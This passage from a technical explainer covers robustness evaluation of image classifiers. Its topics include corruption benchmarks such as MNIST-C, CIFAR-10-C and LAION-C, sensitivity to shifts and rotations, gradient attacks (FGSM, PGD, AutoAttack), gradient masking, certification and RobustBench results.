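| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 16.31 | 52.14 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 62.54 | 30.30 | 24.39 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 53.75 | 63.73 | 50.24 |
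| Edges only | 67.17 | 79.76 | 78.47 | 62.81 |

The adversarially trained network was trained on images perturbed to make it fail. The capsule network is an alternative design. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents ABS, which learns what the digits of each class look like and assigns an image to the class that best explains it.

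All four classifiers are within a percentage point of one another in accuracy on clean digits. On corrupted digits, the plain network has the highest average accuracy, and the adversarially trained network beats it on only one of the 15 corruptions, the outlines. Mu and Gilmer included the other three classifiers mostly because they were designed to resist adversarial perturbations, so the result is good evidence that such resistance need not carry over to other changes. The classifiers also have different weaknesses. ABS, for example, is the most accurate of the four under the brightness corruption and the least accurate when a stripe is added.

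### Rounding pixels to black and white

The distribution of MNIST's pixel values probably explains why the adversarially trained network fails under changes in brightness. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) finds that about 82% of the pixels are near 0 (black) and 8% near 1 (white). A network can therefore round every pixel to 0 or 1 and lose almost none of the information it needs to recognise the digit. Under the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, an adversary can only raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding at 0.5 undoes both changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy classifier that in this way resists changes of up to about 0.5.

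Rounding does not help against larger changes. If a corruption adds 0.6 to every pixel, with 1 as the maximum, a person sees a white digit on a grey background. Rounding turns the background white too, so the digit disappears. Rounding also doesn't remove impulse noise, because the affected pixels are already fully black or white.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the adversarially trained network's training method, gives direct evidence that the network does something like this. In a network trained this way, the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, so it in effect produced three copies of the image with different thresholds. Mu and Gilmer suggest that thresholding explains the poor MNIST-C scores, but they did not test this, for example by removing the thresholds. Thresholding can't be the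 only cause of failure on the brightness corruption, since the capsule network, which was not adversarially trained, did even worse.

Colour photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so rounding them would destroy much of the information a CIFAR-10 classifier needs. Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but reduces it on MNIST-C.

### Checking two summary scores

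Mu and Gilmer give the plain network's mean accuracy on MNIST-C as 91.21%. Their individual results average to this figure only if the clean test set is included as a sixteenth corruption. The mean over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.7%. The other classifiers' means have the same error, and correcting it lowers them by up to 1.5 points without changing their order.

A larger problem affects the relative mCE of the adversarially trained network, which is 449 with the plain network as the baseline. The score averages 15 ratios of its accuracy loss to the plain network's. The average ratio is about 4.5, but some tiny denominators inflate it. Under brightness, the adversarially trained network loses 53.76 points and the plain one 1.90, a ratio of 28.3. The 15 ratios add up to 67.4, so brightness alone accounts for 42% of the score.

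Leaving brightness out reduces the score from 449 to 279. Dividing the adversarially trained network's average drop (19.6 points) by the plain network's (8.5 points) gives 229. The adversarially trained network is clearly less robust on any of these calculations, but the "four and a half times" figure is so high largely because brightness changes barely affect the plain network. Anyone reporting a relative score should also report the individual drops.

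### When training resembles the test

Mu and Gilmer tested whether training on many corruptions would make a network robust in general. They trained the plain network further on 30 of their 31 operations and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each operation. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%, so the network could easily learn the corruptions it saw.

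The small gain is uneven across the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C. Accuracy on held-out translation rose from 56% to 87%, but accuracy on the stripe fell from 91% to 75% and on scaling from 96% to 85%. Average accuracy on the 14 corruptions other than translation fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%. Accuracy on translation may have risen because several of the other operations, such as shear and elastic stretching, also move parts of the digit.

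Training on images that resemble the test corruptions can raise a benchmark score even when researchers exclude the exact corruptions from training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different augmentations (random changes to the training images), none of which included motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes still did much better on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes brought no gain. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur.

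To measure resemblance, they describe each operation $t$ by a vector $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a separate network. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average vector to the closest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

They use the closest sample instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise's share of the mixture was almost zero. They then built 512 schemes from nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, schemes closer to the corruption strongly tended to give lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6).

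If scores depend on resemblance, gains on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. Mintun and colleagues therefore made CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ and ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ using corruptions that are far from the usual ones by this measure. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did considerably worse on the new sets, though some still beat ordinary training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

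Current CIFAR-10 results show both leakage and real progress. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained one type of network in many ways and tested each version on both sets.

| Added to ordinary training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| Erasing random patches | 95.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
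| TrivialAugment (random geometric and colour changes) | 96.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 96.8% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| All of these, generated images and painting styles, with longer training | 97.0% | 93.5% | 88.4% |

They left out the noise types in the test sets, but TrivialAugment's standard operations include contrast changes, which are one of the 15 test corruptions. From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 22 points on CIFAR-10-C and 18 on the dissimilar set, so about four-fifths of the gain carried over. Erasing patches adds about one point on CIFAR-10-C and eight on the dissimilar set, so a researcher who used only CIFAR-10-C would have dismissed it.

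*ODF-Net* avoids the problem by training only on clean images. An ordinary 18-layer ResNet trained this way correctly classifies 75.3% of defocused CIFAR-10 images, averaged over severities, and the modified version 79.3%. The four-point gain is small compared with the gains from augmentation, but it can't come from training on similar images.

With ImageNet-C, it is harder to tell what a network was trained on, because the best networks learn from huge collections of images before they are trained on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network that learns from unlabelled images. With a simple classifier on top, it scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, which learns with weaker supervision than hand labels. *Robust-GCD* (2026) points out that DINO pretraining includes brightness and contrast changes as augmentations,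 so the brightness and contrast corruptions in ImageNet-C are hardly new to a DINO network.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the same is true of ImageNet-C as a whole. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. They designed six distortions that should be rare online, including mosaics of other pictures, overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. To compare networks with people, they reduced the task to 16 broad classes.

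| | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G (large network trained on web images) | 67.5% |
| Best of 19 people | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024 and are now several generations old. Li and colleagues take the best networks' scores as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected images, because those networks had probably never seen such distortions. One of the distortions redraws the image in vertical lines. Further training on the distortions raised one large network's score on these line images from 51% to 94%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them.

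At the highest severity in LAION-C, small picture patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks use the background that still shows. They also set the top severities so that either people or a standard network would do no better than guessing. This makes LAION-C a poor test of brittleness, though it is a good test of what networks can extract from a badly damaged image.

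Smaller networks still do poorly on the newer sets. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers, a common type of network that processes an image in patches, after removing some of the patches' data to save computation. At severity 5, they classify 47% to 51% of images correctly on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC.

### Why a shift of one pixel matters

The plain network did worst on translated images in MNIST-C, which is surprising because engineers designed convolutional networks partly to recognize an object regardless of its position. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector at every position. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the map of responses $r(x)$ moves one pixel too, and the sum $\sum_x r(x)$ stays the same. If a network computed its output from such sums, shifting the image would not change the output, except for anything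 lost at the edges.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how far real networks depart from this. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and shifted or resized each by one pixel in several ways. When they moved the window used to crop the image, the top answer changed for about 5% to 14% of images. When they placed a shrunken copy on a black background and moved that, it changed for up to 30%. (These are changes of answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller.)

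The main cause is subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only every second response at several stages. If a detector responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps the even positions, a one-pixel shift can remove the response. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, subsamples by a factor of 60 overall, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts.

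The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why this is not enough in neural networks. After blurring and subsampling, a single bright point gives the values (0, 4, 4, 0), and the same point shifted by one pixel gives (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8. But networks also apply nonlinear steps, and a step that keeps only values above 5 changes the sums to 0 and 6. In ImageNet networks with added blur, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer for about 15% of the small images on black backgrounds.

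Training on randomly cropped images does not solve the problem either, because networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in images like those they trained on. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's photos of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the face. Shifting a test image almost never changed the network's prediction if the image closely resembled training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images.

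Azulay and Weiss trained a network on CIFAR-10 with no subsampling at all. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at around 80%, but this method requires too much computation for large images.

### Random and worst-case rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared random rotations and shifts with the worst ones that a search could find. They rotated each image by an angle $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to about 10% of its width and height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

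$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

The full search covered 31 rotation angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. An image counted as correct only if the classifier got every combination right.

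| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies about 60% of images under a random rotation and shift, but almost every image has some rotation and shift that makes the network misclassify it. Finding one takes few attempts. If a fifth of the possible transformations of an image cause an error, the chance that the classifier is right on ten random ones is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%.

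Engstrom and colleagues ruled out cropping at the edges as the reason for the low accuracy. They added a black border to CIFAR-10 images so that no part of the image was lost, and a network trained on the bordered images still scored only 6.6% in the full search.

Shifts alone lowered accuracy much less. The MNIST network got 98.6% of digits right after random shifts of up to three pixels, while Mu and Gilmer's plain network got 56.3% right on MNIST-C's translations. These results come from different networks, and the tests also differ because Mu and Gilmer chose a severity that would cause errors.

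Following the slope of the loss upwards, the usual way to search for adversarial perturbations, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 62.7%, while trying ten random rotations and shifts reduced it much further. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on one of them. A tester who relied on such a search would greatly overestimate robustness to rotation.

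Training on random rotations and shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy in the full search from 2.8% to 58.9%. Training each time on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.2%. Slightly widening the range of training transformations, and taking a vote among the network's answers to several randomly transformed copies of each image, raised it to 81.5%. All three networks were trained on the kinds of transformations used in the test, so these figures don't measure robustness to other changes. Training networks to resist small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raised accuracy in the full search only to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

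## Testing on adversarially perturbed images

Engstrom and colleagues could test a classifier on 775 combinations of rotation and shift because only three numbers define each one. When every number in an image can change slightly, there are far too many possibilities to try. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise or fall by 8/255, there would be $2^{3072}$ perturbed images, a number with 925 digits. Testers therefore use the slope of the classifier's loss to search for perturbed images that it misclassifies. A successful search proves that the classifier makes an error, but a search may fail either because the classifier is robust or because the search was too weak. Researchers have repeatedly published high robustness figures that a better search later brought close to zero.

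### The threat model

The tester starts with a threat model, which states what an adversary knows and what she may change. A norm measures the size of the change, and a budget limits it. On CIFAR-10, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

In a white-box test, the adversary knows the whole classifier, including its weights, and can calculate gradients. In a black-box test, she can only submit images and see the output. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues assume the white-box setting in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Keeping the classifier secret would be weak protection, because they found that perturbations made for one ordinary network often fool others too. An adversary can therefore train her own network and use it to make the perturbations.

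The tester then runs the search on every test image that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and the search finds a harmful perturbation for 4,000 of those 9,000, the estimated robust accuracy is 50%.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is easiest to derive for a linear classifier. Suppose one separates horses from deer with the score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and answers "horse" if the score is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, then

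$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\ge\; -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The adversary reaches this limit by setting $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, each by the full budget. With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. A score of 0.9 (71% confidence in "horse") becomes −0.06, and the answer changes to "deer".

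Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017. The adversary changes the score 55 times as much because all 3,072 small effects add up. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is greater for larger images.

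A neural network isn't linear, but for small changes its loss $\ell$ is roughly linear in the pixel values:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}$$

The same argument then gives the perturbation that raises this approximate loss the most:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values, only once. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but with slopes with respect to the weights, and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

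### Projected gradient descent

The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger, so one big step may miss the most harmful perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works like this:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.
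3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and stop early if the classifier's answer becomes wrong.
6. If the answer is still right, start again from another random point.

The method increases the loss, so "ascent" would be a more accurate name than "descent". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a step of 2/255 with the budget of 8/255. A pixel value can therefore move from its original level to the edge of the budget in four steps, and the remaining steps let the search change direction. A thorough version with 50 steps and ten starting points needs up to 500 gradient calculations per image, or up to five million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

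For an $\ell_2$ budget, the tester steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. If the perturbation becomes too long, she shrinks it to the permitted length.

### Adversarial training

Developers can use the same search to make a classifier more robust. Ordinary training chooses weights $\theta$ that lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training chooses weights that lower the average worst-case loss:

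$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

At each training step, the developer runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

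Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, but it improves robustness to adversarial perturbations. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues described it and its variants as the only general-purpose defences that had remained effective over time, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

Further training can lower a classifier's robust accuracy on test images, a problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows this in an 18-layer ResNet, whose robust test accuracy jumps when the developer first lowers the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then falls as training continues. Developers therefore often keep the best version saved during training. They should choose it using images held out from the training set, because choosing it by test score would inflate that score.

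### How a classifier can hide its gradients

An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the share of images still classified correctly under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

The bound can be very loose if the classifier's slopes are useless to the attacker. Suppose a developer makes the horse-and-deer classifier first round each pixel value to one of 16 levels, 17/255 apart. A tiny change to a value almost never alters the rounded value, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM then produces no perturbation, and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

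It is in fact as weak as before. If the pixel values lie evenly between the levels, a change of 8/255 pushes 8 values in every 17 across to the next level, and each of those then moves by 17/255. The average movement is still 8/255, so the score still falls by about 0.96. An attacker only has to calculate the slopes as if the rounding step were absent. (Rounding to black and white does protect MNIST digits at the usual budget, because few of their pixels are grey.)

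Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often happens by accident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but if "horse" then leads by 300 points instead of 3, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. The predicted probabilities then equal their targets, so the gradient of the loss is zero. Randomness has a similar effect, because if a network adds fresh noise to each image, the gradient changes from one calculation to the next and the attacker has to average over many.

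*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler case, which can affect attacks designed to shrink the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. If one score has a much steeper gradient than the other, the attack mostly follows that gradient and may miss perturbations that would succeed by changing both scores.

Researchers are still finding defences that appear more robust than they are. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, masks its gradients under some settings. It also cites Kassis and colleagues, who tested defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. These defences lost their apparent robustness once the gradients were calculated correctly.

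### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An attack tailored to one defence, called an adaptive attack, is the most convincing test, but it takes expert work and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It runs them in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
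- The second is the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. This loss divides the gap between the correct score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 7, 4 and 1 with the first class correct, the ratio is 3/6, and it is still one half if all the scores are 100 times larger. The attack aims at particular wrong classes in turn.
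- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the most harmful one within the budget.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change only if it helps.

Square Attack is therefore a safeguard against gradient masking. It is less efficient than a good gradient attack because it finds useful changes by trial and error. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, attacks could change only 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, and a random search did worse than a gradient-guided one on three of five networks, by 9.8 points on one of them.

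According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended classifiers and found that all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten points.

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes three kinds of classifier that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. If another attack gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that as well. On the RobustBench website, the organisers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

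AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The developers of one classifier on the list had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, but more than ten points of that reduction came from Square Attack, a sign that the gradient attacks had failed. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

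### A fast training method that fails

Because PGD requires so much computation, many developers instead train against the one-step FGSM attack, which takes two gradient calculations per training step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) compare four such methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Two, RS-FGSM and N-FGSM, add random noise during training. Another, $\ell^p$-FGSM, is their own.

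| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Clean accuracy, other results | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% | – | – |
| RS-FGSM | 80.14% | 35.77% | 83.61% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% | 81.64% | 49.51% |
| $\ell^p$-FGSM | 79.81% | 42.43% | 81.67% | 51.31% |

The FGSM-trained network has the best clean accuracy in the AutoAttack results, but it misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes robust to the one-step attack used in training but stays vulnerable to multi-step attacks, so a developer who tested it only with FGSM would think it robust. The failure sets in abruptly as perturbations grow. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained and tested a network at 4/255 instead, it kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Catastrophic overfitting also occurs on ImageNet, where FGSM training at 6/255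 left a robust accuracy of 0.08%.

Mehouachi and Jabari trace the failure to gradients that concentrate on a few pixel values. FGSM moves all $d$ values by the same amount, however small their slopes. The angle $\theta$ between the gradient $g$ and the FGSM step satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If all slopes are equal in size, the angle is zero. If only 100 of the 3,072 values have equal slopes and the rest have almost none, the cosine is 0.18 and the angle is about 80 degrees, so the step hardly follows the gradient. In their experiments, the gradients became concentrated just as the collapse began. Their own method uses a norm between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ for the training perturbations and adjusts it to each image's gradient, which prevented the collapse. This supports their explanation, although other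 changes to the training, such as added noise, can prevent the collapse too.

The table also shows how hard it is to compare attacks across experiments. The two sets of results must come from different trained networks, because their clean accuracies differ, by nearly seven points for N-FGSM, and RS-FGSM scores 0.00% under the supposedly weaker attack and 35.77% under AutoAttack. Some of the fall from 51.31% to 42.43%, which Mehouachi and Jabari offer as an example of AutoAttack's greater strength, may therefore be due to training.

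PGD and AutoAttack can reduce the same network's accuracy to similar levels. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 55.92% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 55.19% under AutoAttack for networks of the same type.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to test the attack instead of the classifier. They alter the classifier so that every image certainly has a harmful perturbation, then see whether the attack finds one. They call this the binarization test, and for each test image it goes as follows:

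1. Make many randomly perturbed copies of the image that lie well inside the budget, and a few that lie exactly on its edge.
2. Run them all through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer.
3. Replace the network's final layer with a new one that has only two classes, "inside" and "edge", and train it until it separates the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this altered network, starting from the clean image. The network labels the clean image "inside", and at least one image within the budget is labelled "edge", so a strong enough attack must be able to change the answer.
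5. Try the same number of random perturbations. If they succeed about as often as the attack, the test is too easy and its result means little.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which later proved much weaker than their developers had reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed.

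For one defence, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, the original attack found the planted perturbation only 4% of the time. This was because the code mistakenly kept updating the averages that some layers use to rescale their values. Those averages should stay fixed after training, so the network was changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted perturbation every time and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to about 1%.

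Passing the binarization test doesn't prove that an attack is adequate. In one faulty evaluation that passed, the attack was sound, but the developers had set it to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this error because its altered network always classifies the clean image correctly.

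The standard test also assumes that the last layer computes weighted sums. This is true of almost all networks, but the test needs adapting for the exceptions.

### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer for a particular image. For the linear horse-and-deer classifier, such a perturbation can lower the "horse" score by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, or 0.96 in the example, so the answer "horse" is certified if the score exceeds that amount. The attack lowers the score by exactly this amount, so it changes the answer whenever the score is below it.

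A simple method for networks tracks the range each value can take. Each pixel lies between $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$, which limits the values in the first layer, which in turn limit those in the second, and so on. The image is certified if the lowest score these ranges allow for the correct class is above the highest score they allow for every other class.

These ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose two values in a layer both equal the same pixel value, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the ranges alone would allow anything from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. This excess width builds up over many layers, so the method fails to certify many images that are safe. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained with certification in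 mind.

Randomised smoothing is another approach for $\ell_2$ budgets. The developer classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and takes the most common answer. If the classifier would give that answer for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p$ = 97.7%, the safe length is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, which is the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10. Since the developer can only estimate $p$ from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

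Certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it, is the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. It is a lower bound, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a verifier certifies 4,000 of 10,000 test images as robust, and the classifier gets another 4,500 wrong, either with or without an attack. Robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%, because the status of the other 1,500 images is unknown. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, while the lower bound holds unless the verifier is wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

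### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the list had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 75.28%, compared with an average of 53.44% for the 98 classifiers listed for that budget.

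The leading model comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a step to the best existing adversarially trained networks. The step replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image, but an adversary can exploit them.

| Benchmark and budget | Previous best | With MeanSparse |
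|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% |

Like rounding, the added step has a slope of zero wherever it replaces a value, so some of the gain might come from gradient masking. Amini and colleagues tried an attack designed for their method, which lowered the score but left part of the gain. The unmodified network's 73.71% is therefore more reliable than the point and a half gained with the added step.

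Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list has no classifiers from after 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported one with 74.97% robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Its clean accuracy, 95.76%, is higher than the leader's. Its robust accuracy is lower by 31 images in 10,000, which is too small a difference to settle which of the two is more robust.

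Much of the recent progress comes from more training data. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network with different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a diffusion model. Using nine generated images for every real one, instead of real images alone, raised the network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.85% to 73.77% and its accuracy on unperturbed images from 77.16% to 94.40%.

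MNIST is much closer to being solved than CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy on MNIST has been above 90% at the usual perturbation budget of 0.3 since about 2019, while on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is still only around a third. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, and researchers now use MNIST mainly to compare certification methods. High robustness at 0.3 is also less impressive than it sounds, because Schott and colleagues found that the best-known adversarially trained MNIST network was not much better than rounding the pixels to black and white.

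### Robustness to other norms

These figures hold only for the stated norm. For example, consider two versions of the horse-and-deer classifier, one that spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 values and one that uses only 100 of them, with larger weights. The table gives the largest change in each score that an adversary can cause.

| What the adversary may do | 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 100 weights of size 0.1 |
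|---|---|---|
| Change every value by 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Make any change of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Change any ten values by their full range | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The classifier with 100 weights is three times as resistant to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but ten times as vulnerable to an adversary that can change only a few values, each by any amount. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget favours this kind of classifier because such training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

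Real networks show the same pattern. Schott and colleagues found that changing a few pixels fooled the $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network more easily than an undefended one, and that the trained network was still highly vulnerable to $\ell_2$ perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues showed that $\ell_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10 gave almost no protection against the worst rotations and shifts.

In the other direction, Mehouachi and Jabari report that networks trained on $\ell_2$ or the similar $\ell_4$ perturbations kept only 20% to 40% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. However, they used a budget of 8/255 for every norm, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation within that budget can be up to 55 times as long in $\ell_2$ norm as an $\ell_2$ perturbation. The low scores may therefore reflect the small size of the training perturbations as much as their norm.

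RobustBench tests each classifier only under the kind of perturbation it was built to resist, so a high rank there is no evidence that the classifier resists other kinds. Talluri describes a separate benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 classifiers against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each classifier, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for classifiers that did well on average. That result depends on the maximum attack strength tested. In his own tests of leading classifiers under several norms, Talluri found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

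### Signs of an unreliable evaluation

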